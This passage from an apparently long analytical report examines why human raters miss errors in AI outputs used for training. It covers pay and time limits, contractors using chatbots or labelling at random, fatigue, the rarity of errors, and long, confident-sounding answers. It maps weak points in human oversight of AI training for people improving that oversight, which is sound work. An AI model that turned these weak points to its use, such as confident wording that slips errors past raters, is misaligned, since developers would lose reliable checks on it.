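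Reviewers may also know less than the people they review. A business specialist who had worked for Outlier said a non-specialist marked down one of their responses. Managers often discouraged appeals in such cases and told workers to raise their average by submitting more good work. Only 14% of survey respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. Raters who don't know which mistakes count can't do much to avoid them, though they can always see the clock. Workers who fail to meet the standards can lose pay, since 31% of respondents reported being suspended at some point and most of those went unpaid during the suspension.

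Bonuses for accuracy reward the right thing, but they may have to be large. In the version of the example where raters who miss the error choose at random, spending 30 minutes instead of 15 raises the chance of a correct label from 0.58 to 0.70. The extra time costs the rater $5 in other work, so it pays only if a correct label earns a bonus of at least

$$\frac{\$5}{0.70-0.58} \approx \$42$$

which is more than eight times the pay for the item. If only half of the pairs contain an error, the required bonus doubles, and it grows again if the contractor verifies only some of the labels. Quick checks make it much cheaper. At 15 seconds per check, the break-even bonus falls to about $10, so the same offer could motivate an expert who knows where to look and have no effect on a generalist.

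Wen and colleagues' raters could earn bonuses, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers the model gave to the passage questions after RLHF. A bonus can encourage raters to use all the time they have, but it doesn't extend the time limit.

Some raters evidently want to check more than their employer pays for. Jackson-Artis had to enter details about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about, and pictured a newly diagnosed patient sitting in a parked car, reading her edits. The Telus rater said the rule on overruns made it harder to do the job accurately. Under flat or capped pay, though, raters who do extra checking earn less per hour than colleagues who don't, and may well leave sooner.

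### Asking a chatbot to do the rating

The fastest way to finish an item is to have a chatbot do the rating. At the assumed rate of $5 per item, a rater who spends three minutes pasting both responses into a chatbot and copying its verdict earns $100 an hour. Wang and colleagues barred their raters from using language models, and contractors that supply raters to OpenAI do the same.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026, 404 Media) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said contractors had been fired for using AI. One of them said colleagues used it "all the time" and that many had been caught. Another contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the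 work. Two of the sources worked for Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to train AI. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

These accounts show that the practice exists and that people lose work over it, but not how common it is. Low pay is unlikely to be the only cause. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports pay above $50 an hour on some assignments, while People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* gives $50 as the maximum. Either figure is several times what the Bard raters earned. The contractor with the termination letter said they needed "a little boost" and found no joy in the work.

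Contractors rely on human reviewers to detect the practice. One document that Cox quotes tells reviewers not to use AI detection software, because it is unreliable, and not to tell raters what gave them away. Reviewers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. The first two signs require written text, so they can appear in a rater's justification but not in a bare choice between two responses. Fast work can come from a chatbot or from an expert who already knows the answer, and a dishonest rater can wait before submitting. When pay is capped at the AET, the rater earns the same by waiting as by finishing early and starting another item.

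Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, told the media organisation More Perfect Union that raters were instructed to ask Google's Gemini when they did not know something, instead of researching it themselves. This could reduce an hour of research to five minutes. AWU-CWA and TechEquity include his account in their report. It is one person's recollection, but the check he describes is particularly weak because he was working on Google's own AI models. A model that has learned a false claim may well confirm it when a rater asks.

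Having several raters per item also helps less when the raters use chatbots. If five people label an item independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five instead copy the same verdict from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, each label is more reliable, but the majority is right only 80% of the time. The labels would also agree perfectly, which a developer could easily mistake for quality.

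A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. They doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. If one rater in ten did this and the rest were right 70% of the time, the overall share of correct labels would fall to 68% if that rater chose at random, and to 63% if they always chose the worse response. A company that pays on submission, without reviewing the work, pays this rater as much as a careful one.

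### Better-paid expert projects

In the last two years, developers have also bought more work from specialists, often on better terms. Scale AI once relied on large numbers of low-paid labellers but has gradually hired people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other qualifications, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI turned increasingly to companies that find experts, such as Mercor. In El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei*, a school social worker from Florida earns as much from 20 hours a week with Mercor as from 40 in her regular job. Some specialists in the interviews Mint describes can earn 400 to 800 Australian dollars an hour, although such tasks are rare.

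Tasks can also take much longer. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article on Mercor's workforce, follows a writer called Katya. An advertisement for work from $45 an hour led her to Mercor's site, and each task on her first project took several hours. At the advertised rate, a three-hour task would cost $135, as much as 27 of the $5 items in the example. Someone with three hours can open sources, read them and change their mind, which a five-minute AET makes almost impossible.

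Much of this time isn't spent rating, so several hours per expert task doesn't mean several hours of checking per preference label. Katya and several hundred colleagues wrote questions that users might ask, then an ideal answer to each, and then a detailed list of criteria for a good answer. The social worker's team writes instructions for a model, while a separate team reviews what the model produces. Careful criteria can improve every later judgment that relies on them, but catching factual errors in a later response also depends on the person or program that applies the criteria, and on the time or sources available then.

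Reviewing can also pay less than writing. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the essayist circe describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier while at university. He also found and corrected the first wrong line in a model's solution, which is close to pure verification. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, at $25. Reviewers on such terms have a reason to finish quickly and get back to writing. When the model solved a problem too easily, he earned nothing for the time he had spent on it. Another Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about two-hour tasks that paid only if the worker made the AI fail. Rules like these reward workers for finding failures, so someone near the end of the two hours could be tempted to report a doubtful one.

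The work is also insecure. In *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, Vermes describes a woman with a doctorate who took a $55-an-hour job with Mercor and learned about two weeks into her first project that the contract was ending. GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters of Google's AI in 2025, many of them with advanced degrees, according to the Deccan Herald. People who expect a project to end soon have a reason to work as many hours as they can while it lasts. Katya's first project stopped after two days, and Mercor later cancelled it. The company then offered her another, rating chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Training began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she kept working until she had to sleep, according to 凤凰网.

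## Fatigue and the difficulty of finding rare errors

Late in a shift, a rater can miss an error they would have caught at the start. One possible reason is the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection during a long watch. Another is what survey researchers call satisficing, or settling for a good-enough answer to save effort. People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even at the start of a shift. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Rest may help a tired rater, but it won't change how often a rater expects to find an error.

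### Long watches

According to the review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines in 1943, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why. He had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Detection dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting watches to 30 minutes. In his experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the drop, while urging observers to concentrate had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since then.

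Observers who report fewer double jumps may have become worse at seeing them, or they may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by also counting false alarms. If H is the share of real errors that a person reports and F is the share of correct items that they wrongly report as errors, then

$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad \lambda = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

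where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the person tells errors from correct items. The second, λ, is the criterion, and it rises when the person demands more evidence. A rater's sensitivity s is the value of H for the claims they check, so a change in either quantity can lower it.

Suppose a rater starts by reporting 80% of errors with a 10% false-alarm rate, and later reports only 60% of errors. If only the criterion has changed, the false-alarm rate falls to 3%, and the rater needs a reason to report doubtful cases. If only d′ has changed, the rate rises to 24%, and the rater may need rest or an easier task.

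Many vigilance studies can't separate a loss of discrimination from a higher criterion for reporting a target. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that observers in these studies raise very few false alarms, so the false-alarm rate has little room to fall, and a higher criterion then looks like a loss of discrimination. Researchers have disagreed about the cause of declining detection since 1963. A meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 found a loss of discrimination in most conditions, but Thomson and colleagues later challenged this kind of evidence with an experiment in which participants reported words that named four-legged animals. One group also saw the names of other creatures, which produced enough false alarms to measure. The criterion rose over time, but participants remained just as good at telling the two kinds of animal apart. Klein and Feltmate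 accept that some measured losses are artefacts but think it is unwarranted to dismiss all of them. They also warn that people who briefly stop paying attention report fewer real and fewer false targets, which is easy to mistake for a higher criterion.

The largest test outside the laboratory found no decline in detection. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed mammograms from more than a million women, read by 360 experts. The share of cancers that the experts found did not change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because of fewer false alarms, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In one arm of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders and both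 showed the same pattern, so easier cases coming last can't explain it. In an earlier Norwegian study, detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, and false alarms fell by 19%. Both results are consistent with experts requiring stronger evidence to recall a woman as they read more cases.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differed from Mackworth's. A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert decides, whereas the clock hand's double jump is over in a moment. The experts also chose their own pace and breaks. An AI response stays on the screen too, so in this respect rating is more like reading mammograms than watching Mackworth's clock. But raters with a timer have less control over their pace.

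### Effort and fatigue in text labelling

A rater who satisfices could find the error but stops at the first acceptable answer. Raters can do this on the first item of the day, but tiredness makes it more tempting. One possible sign is a long run of identical labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) measured such runs as three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, which the researchers interpret as a drift into labelling on autopilot.

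That evidence is weak, however. If the dataset's final labels were in random order, the average run would be about 1.6 labels long. The later runs are only slightly longer, and a batch with fewer positive tweets could produce them even if the raters were just as careful.

Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh, about two months later, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but most of the speed-up came before agreement fell, and faster labels were no less likely to agree. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework and exams spread the later work over more days. But people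 working separately would rarely reach the same tweet within a minute of each other, and this happened 901 times. The students couldn't see each other's labels in the software, but they may have sat together and discussed some of the tweets. If so, agreement fell partly because they stopped working together.

Other studies found stable work or gains from practice:

- In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked phrases in research papers that they found annoying. Hidden repeats tested their consistency, and they kept their labels on 61 and 67 of 80 repeats. For one annotator, the share of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. For the other, it was flat within each of two batches but jumped between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% of the items from 2026 papers. The annotators had labelled the batches on different days.
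- *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that time per item fell over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. The researchers ignored everything after the 50th tweet because the data contained possible signs of fatigue, so they didn't test whether quality fell later.
- *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) followed crowdworkers who described images and answered or verified questions about them. Over their whole time on the task, accuracy fell by an insignificant 1.5% on average while the workers became more efficient. Their writing also became slightly simpler, which could be a mild form of satisficing. Workers could stop whenever they felt tired, and raters on a fixed shift often can't.

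A rater's standards can also shift within one evening. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight reports in an AI safety competition, seven of them in a single sitting. His average score for presentation rose from 2.50 for the first four to 3.25 for the last four, and he concluded that his standard had dropped. But the two halves contained different reports, and putting his eight scores in random order would produce a difference at least this large about half the time. The better evidence is that he reread the first four and decided he had been too harsh on two.

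None of these studies measured whether people miss more factual errors as a session goes on. They give more reason to worry about standards shifting between days than about a steady decline within a session. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which compared screen layouts for labelling hate speech, reports suspected effects of order and fatigue but did not test for them.

### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much like baggage screeners. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people also gave up sooner on images without one.

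*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, observers' criterion for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not change significantly. The shift was about as large in radiologists and security officers as in novices, and it didn't depend reliably on time limits. The average may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, low prevalence didn't increase misses, perhaps because the task was easy.

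The effect also seems to occur in clinical work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than when six of them later reviewed all 100 cases together. Some of that difference could be because the radiologists knew the later session was a study, since experts don't always perform the same in experiments as in clinics.

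People can miss a rare kind of target even when targets are common overall. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see. A rater who finds wrong dates every day could overlook a rare error such as an invented court case.

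The effect depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Without feedback, people who sort items along a continuous scale can do the opposite and widen a category as its members become rarer. Raters often get little feedback on individual items, so as rude answers become less common, they might start to mark mildly curt ones as rude, even while they miss more false dates.

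### Rarer errors in better models

A developer who improves a model also makes its errors rarer, and raters may then miss a larger share of the errors that remain. They can do this without being careless. Someone who only wants to maximize the number of correct verdicts should set the criterion at

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where p is the share of items that contain an error. With an assumed d′ of 2, this person would miss 16% of errors when half of the items contain one, 54% when a tenth do, and 90% when one in a hundred does. The people in Wolfe and colleagues' study shifted much less than this. But the formula treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, and so does a contractor who pays only for the share of correct verdicts. If a missed error matters more, as it does in medical advice, the rater should report more doubtful cases.

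The shift also makes progress look greater than it is. Suppose an old model makes 500 errors in 1,000 responses and a new one makes 10, and that raters miss 7% of the old model's errors and 30% of the new model's, the same miss rates as in the visual search experiment. The raters would report 465 errors in the old model and seven in the new one, which is a 66-fold improvement instead of the true 50-fold. Users would still be better off, because the number of missed errors would fall from 35 to three. But a developer trying to find those last three would get less help from each rater than before.

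Preference labels could also become less accurate. Suppose that errors become rare and the 30-minute rater from the earlier example stops after half the usual checks and recognises 60% of the errors they check instead of 80%. The chance of catching a single error falls from 40% to 15%. When the flawed response looks slightly better, the label is then right 49% of the time instead of 64%, although the time limit and the length of the text haven't changed.

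It isn't clear whether a rater's expectations would depend on the share of claims that are false or the share of response pairs that contain a false claim. If 2% of claims are false, a response pair with 50 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one false claim. Raters would then see flawed pairs every day, even though almost every claim they looked up was true. Visual search experiments can't settle this because they count targets per image. Raters comparing two responses must also choose one, so they can't simply report that nothing is wrong, as people in those experiments could.

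### Breaks, session caps and rotation

Breaks helped Mackworth's observers, and Klein and Feltmate describe another early experiment in which 30 seconds of interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Later laboratory results are mixed. In the mammography data, experts were more willing to recall women after a break of at least 20 minutes, but they found no more cancers. A break may therefore partly reset the criterion. This would help raters who have become too reluctant to report errors, but for others it would only add false alarms.

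The case for strict session caps is weaker. At one airport, some screeners worked their usual 20-minute sessions, while others chose when to stop, up to an hour. The two groups detected simulated threats equally well. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting mammography experts choose their own session length, up to 200 cases. Raters who lose pay when they stop don't have the same freedom, so a paid break or a cap may still help them.

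Rotating the order of items doesn't seem to improve detection. In the mammography trial, the second expert read each batch in reverse so that the two experts would be tired at different points, but they found no more cancers. Rotation does prevent changes in a rater's strictness from favouring one model. If a rater sees all of model A's answers on the first day and becomes stricter on the second, model B will look worse than it is. In a random order, the change affects both models about equally.

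### Planted errors

Making errors seem more common directly addresses a rater's expectation that they are rare. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs, but only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection. The bursts also increased false alarms.

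Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) refined this method in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Their 102 students searched 250 images for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the images contained one. Adding 50 images with feedback, either as a block or scattered among the others, improved detection in the original images. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, and the students searched longer before deciding an image had no target. Further experiments suggested that the added images worked by making targets seem more common, with or without feedback. The benefit was largest for the kind of target the researchers had planted most often.

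Many developers already plant items with known answers, called gold questions, to test raters, and they could use the same items to keep raters' expectations of finding errors high. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's real ones. Obvious spelling mistakes probably won't help raters find a plausible false statistic, and the planted errors will need updating as the model changes. Raters would also spend a lot of paid time on planted items. The scattered images in Becker and colleagues' experiment raised the share with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% from 1%, a developer would need 32 planted errors for every 100 real items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having a second person repeat the search, so hiring another rater may sometimes be as good a use of the money.

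Another option is to change the question. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the prevalence effect disappeared when people pointed to the shape that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The effect returned when other researchers then asked people to decide whether the shape they had chosen was a target. For text, a developer could ask each rater to name the claim most likely to be false and then look it up. Relying on a source instead of the rater's impression might keep the effect from returning and would also limit false alarms, but finding the source would still take time.

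## Longer and more complex outputs

A rater may be given anything from a one-line answer to a research report with hundreds of checkable claims. When their time is fixed, raters can check a smaller share of the claims in a longer output. They may also judge each claim less accurately when it appears in a long, polished text, but this is harder to establish.

### How much outputs have grown

In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported that language models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that, in the institute's own test runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning on extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, multiplied the newer model's output by another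 10 to 20.

These counts overstate the growth in what raters read, because they include reasoning that a rater may never see. Ordinary chat answers may have grown very little. Searchable, a vendor that collects ChatGPT answers in bulk, compared answers to the same 287,157 prompts over time. The median answer grew by 5.1%, and 56.8% of the answers became longer. This is a company's own analysis of one product, but it suggests that benchmark token counts are a poor guide to the length of a typical chat reply.

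Some of the length is padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a set of prompts that need only a short answer. For each prompt, the researchers define the shortest response that raters still judge correct, clear and sufficient, and measure how much longer a model's output is. Raters spend time reading the extra words even if those words contain nothing to check.

Length is a much bigger problem in the reports that "deep research" systems write after searching the web for sources. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that one report can contain hundreds of verifiable statements. The chatbot answers in Niwa and colleagues' study averaged 11.3 claims, and annotators needed three minutes per claim. At that rate, checking an average answer takes about 34 minutes, while a report with 300 claims would take 15 hours. Even 15 hours is an underestimate,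 because a single difficult claim in a research report can take hours to check when the evidence is scattered across technical papers.

### Experts checking research reports

Checking every claim in these reports was impractical, so Huang and colleagues selected about 40 claims per report and asked specialists to judge those. The specialists were doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. Each wrote six research questions in areas where they had published as first author. OpenAI's and Google's deep research systems and an open-source system wrote reports answering the questions. Each specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking, one from each system. The study used 15 of these reports, which implies that only five specialists took part.

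The selection favoured claims that were central to a report and claims that an AI fact-checker considered doubtful. Among them, Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims with known answers. They had made 120 of these false by altering real sentences from the reports:

- In one sentence they swapped two cited papers, so that each appeared to have found what the other had.
- In another they changed one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.
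- A third sentence originally named persistence as one of several factors in language learners' listening scores, and the altered version made it the primary factor.

The other 23 hidden claims were correct, narrow in scope and explicitly cited. About a month after the main work, the specialists saw how the hidden claims had been made and agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

Without AI assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly (87 of 143). Rejecting every claim would have scored 84%, because most of the claims were false, so the share of planted errors they caught is more informative than their overall accuracy. The published total implies that they caught between 64 of the 120 errors (53%), if they accepted all 23 correct claims, and 87 (73%), if they wrongly rejected all 23. They therefore missed between a quarter and a half of the errors, while reporting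 high confidence in their judgments.

The specialists had far more time than most raters. The project took more than 400 expert-hours, including the research team's work on a separate set of claims. The first, unassisted pass took 65.5% of the specialists' time on their own reports. If 400 hours had gone into those reports alone, the first pass would have averaged about 25 minutes for each of the 621 claims. The true average was probably lower, but Bard raters had as little as three minutes for an entire answer. The specialists could also consult published work, and Huang and colleagues had asked them for questions whose answers they could verify online in papers, datasets or official reports. They had a reason to be careful, because their pay averaged about $30 an hour and they had to pass the hidden test to receive it in full.

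The rarity of errors is unlikely to explain the misses either. About 41% of the claims were unsupported, counting both the planted errors and the unsupported claims that the systems had written themselves, so a specialist would have been right to expect errors.

The figure is uncertain. If the 143 judgments were independent, the 95% range would be roughly 53% to 69%, but the real range is wider because a few people made all the judgments. The planted errors might also be harder to spot than natural ones, although Huang and colleagues modelled them on mistakes they had seen in real reports. But the specialists chose reports they felt confident about, which should have raised their score.

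If ordinary raters did no better, the sensitivity of 0.8 used in the earlier worked examples would be too high for this kind of material. With a sensitivity of 0.6, the 30-minute rater's chance of catching a single error would fall from 0.40 to 0.30.

### Confident and complicated wording

Long reports also tend to sound authoritative, and Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of that tone in much shorter texts. They varied how assertively models wrote and how complex the language was, from short, simple words to technical terms. The table compares the share of responses in which crowdworkers and the researchers found a factual error or repetition, excluding refusals.

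| Hidden instruction to the model | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Repetition: raters | Repetition: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Write hesitantly | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 3.2% | 15.2% |

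Raters reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did in hesitant responses, but less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. Technical vocabulary alone doesn't seem to have made raters more trusting, since they reported about a fifth to a quarter as many factual errors as the researchers whether the wording was simple or technical.

Raters reported repetition at the same rate in responses written in complex language as in those written with no instruction, even though the researchers found it three times as often in the complex ones. Raters can find repetition without looking anything up, but they have to remember what the response has already said, and understanding the complex text may have used up their attention.

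The researchers labelled only about 60 responses for each of the five settings, so 12.5% and 24.6% correspond to roughly six and 14 responses with a factual error. The repetition figures are based on even fewer cases. The raters labelled a larger set, so the ratios compare overall rates rather than verdicts on the same responses.

Very short working times probably contributed to the low detection rates. Hosking and colleagues asked the raters to check facts using Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 for each pair of responses. Since median pay was more than £13 an hour, a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read both responses, look for seven kinds of error in each and give overall scores. This left little time for searching, so raters could easily have relied on a confident tone to judge whether a claim was true.

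First impressions also affected how raters marked specific errors. In Hosking and colleagues' attention check, raters marked responses taken from a different prompt as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though neither property depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters first decided the response was bad and then expected to find errors in it. Similarly, raters could expect fewer errors in a response that looks thorough, and so mark fewer.

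### Length or difficulty

In the assumed 15-minute example, doubling both the word count and the number of claims cuts coverage from 0.20 to 0.05. Doubling either one alone cuts it to 0.10. Doubling only the word count adds reading time, so the rater can check just five of the 50 claims. With twice as many claims in the same number of words, the rater can still check ten, but there are 100 to check.

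Bańka and Chudziak's simulation isolates the effect of additional claims, because its reviewer makes the same number of checks whatever the output's length. Longer outputs also take more time to read. At Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute, a rater would need 42 minutes to read a 10,000-word report before checking anything, which is longer than many of the time budgets raters have described.

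The specialists who worked with Huang and colleagues largely avoided both problems because they knew which claims to check and had considerable time for each. Their score therefore mostly reflects how well people judge a claim they are examining. It doesn't measure what a rater would have overlooked elsewhere in the report.

The effect of memory and attention is harder to isolate. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues observed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims but performed worse as the report and the list of claims grew longer. A longer report also means a longer session, so fatigue could produce the same decline. For the main study, the researchers built a screen that let specialists jump from a claim to its place in the report, and save their work and return later. These features should help with both problems, but everyone had them, so we can't estimate how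 much they helped.

Hosking and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a confident tone makes raters less suspicious, but their experiment doesn't fully separate tone from length. They noticed that hesitant responses tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. Raters may have caught a larger share of the errors in those responses partly because they had less to check.

Some of the difficulty of the research reports came from their subject matter. In the pilot study, specialists worked more slowly and made more mistakes when a report was slightly outside their field. Someone who studied reinforcement learning for language models, for example, struggled with a report on how such models retrieve documents. Specialists in the main study reached 90.9% on the hidden claims after reviewing evidence that AI agents had gathered, even though the reports were no shorter. They had seen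 the claims several times by then, which may have helped, but the improvement suggests finding the evidence was a large part of the difficulty.

Many sentences in research reports also combine several claims, and Huang and colleagues counted a sentence as unsupported if any part of it was. One sentence correctly named three question sets used to test research agents and correctly described the answers as judged by a model. But it also described all three sets as requiring several steps of reasoning, which is generally not true of one of them. The researchers' AI checker accepted the sentence. A person who checked only the names would make the same mistake, and this can happen in a report of any length.

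Coverage falls with length even if every claim is easy, but the evidence that sensitivity also falls is weaker. Difficult subject matter and confident wording could explain that evidence at least as well as length, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Hosking and colleagues varied length while keeping the errors the same. A direct test could use the 120 planted errors, showing each false sentence to some specialists in a one-page extract and to others in the full report, with the same time to judge it. Any difference between the groups would then come from the surrounding text.

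### When extra text makes checking easier

Extra text can save a rater time if it speeds up checking. Suppose the two responses in the 15-minute example include links to the relevant passages, which add a fifth to the reading time but halve the time per check. Reading then takes six minutes, and the remaining nine are enough for 18 checks instead of ten, so coverage rises from 0.20 to 0.36. With the same added reading time, the rater can check more claims than before as long as the links save more than six seconds per check.

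Showing the steps of a calculation can help in a similar way. Raters can check the steps in order and stop at the first mistake, instead of repeating the whole calculation as they would have to with only a final figure. The steps add claims, but most take only a few seconds to verify. Raters still have to follow the steps, not just note that they are there, because the benefit disappears if the steps look plausible but don't lead to the answer.

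Citations helped expose some of the errors that Huang and colleagues describe. One report claimed that 75% of US participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injectable HIV-prevention drug to daily pills, and cited a press release from the drug's manufacturer. According to the recorded reason for rejecting the claim, the press release mentions neither the trial nor the percentage, and a public registry lists the trial as unfinished until December 2025. Without the citation, a reviewer would have had to search for a source that might not exist.

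A citation can also lead a careful rater to the wrong answer. Another report said that some researchers proposed training reward models specifically to evaluate long texts. The paper it cited does describe an earlier work that way, but the earlier work used existing language models as judges and didn't train a reward model. A rater who opened only the cited paper would have approved the claim. Catching the error required checking the earlier work too, which a rater with a few minutes per item is unlikely to do.

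Checking citations also can't reveal what a report leaves out. A report might accurately describe a small trial with a positive result but ignore a larger review that contradicts it. Every sentence would match its source, but the conclusion would still be misleading. Huang and colleagues include such omissions in their list of errors and ask reviewers to compare claims with the wider literature, which takes expertise as well as time.

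Checking related claims together saves effort but can reduce accuracy. When Huang and colleagues had their AI checker assess related claims in groups of five instead of separately, the cost per claim fell from $1.16 to $0.30, and accuracy fell from 83.4% to 77.9%. A human rater who opens one paper to check five claims might also read it less carefully for each one.

### Why raters prefer longer answers

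Raters often give longer answers higher scores. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. Preferring longer answers could be reasonable, because they may cover more of the question. Hosking and colleagues compare their result to the conversational principle that a speaker should give as much information as needed and no more.

The preference probably also depends on the request. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* cites research in which people favoured direct, concise responses to simple questions. Three paragraphs might help someone planning a move to Australia, but not someone who only wants to know its capital.

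An overall correlation between length and score can't show how much of the preference for longer answers reflects quality. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers and choose the longer one in 60. In 40 of the pairs, the longer answer is also more complete, and it wins 32 of those. In the other 60, the two answers are equally complete, and the longer one wins 28, or 47%. Raters would then show no preference for the longer one when answers are equally complete, even though longer answers win most comparisons overall. With different numbers, raters could still prefer longer answers among equally complete ones.

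Any such adjustment needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the same hurried ratings. If raters miss errors in long answers and researchers use those raters' scores to control for quality, the researchers will overestimate the quality of those answers. The length curve that Hosking and colleagues published has the same limitation, because it includes only the factual errors that raters noticed. Raters marked more factual errors in short and long responses than in medium ones, but the true number in the long responses may have been higher still.

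Work on programming answers is often cited as evidence that wordiness hides mistakes. As Hosking and colleagues summarize it, a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to coding questions with answers written by people. ChatGPT's answers contained errors 52% of the time, but people preferred them 39% of the time, which Kabir and colleagues attributed to their verbose, chatty style.

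Those two percentages don't by themselves show that anyone preferred a wrong answer. If 48% of the chatbot's answers were error-free, all the preferred ones could have been among them. People may also notice a mistake but still prefer the answer because it explains the problem better, which is a different failure from overlooking the mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask people about both correctness and preference, then compare their responses with an independent check of each answer.

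Asking raters about errors before asking for an overall score might reduce the influence of length and style. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters who first marked specific errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to the errors than the scores of a separate group who judged only quality. This shows only that considering the errors changed how people scored the responses, and errors that raters don't find still can't lower the score.

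## What more time per item buys

If raters miss errors because they run out of time, giving them more time should help. Measuring how much it helps requires changing the time while keeping the material the same. Studies of reading questions, search results and computer code come close to doing this, but their results differ on whether more time is better.

### The same questions with and without a limit

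*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test for language models whose questions were also answered by crowdworkers under two conditions. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, and each question has four possible answers. In the timed condition, workers read the question and answers first, then had 40 seconds to search the passage and five more seconds to choose. In the untimed condition, they read the whole passage and answered 20 questions about it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. That averages at most three minutes per question, because workers read the passage once for all 20.

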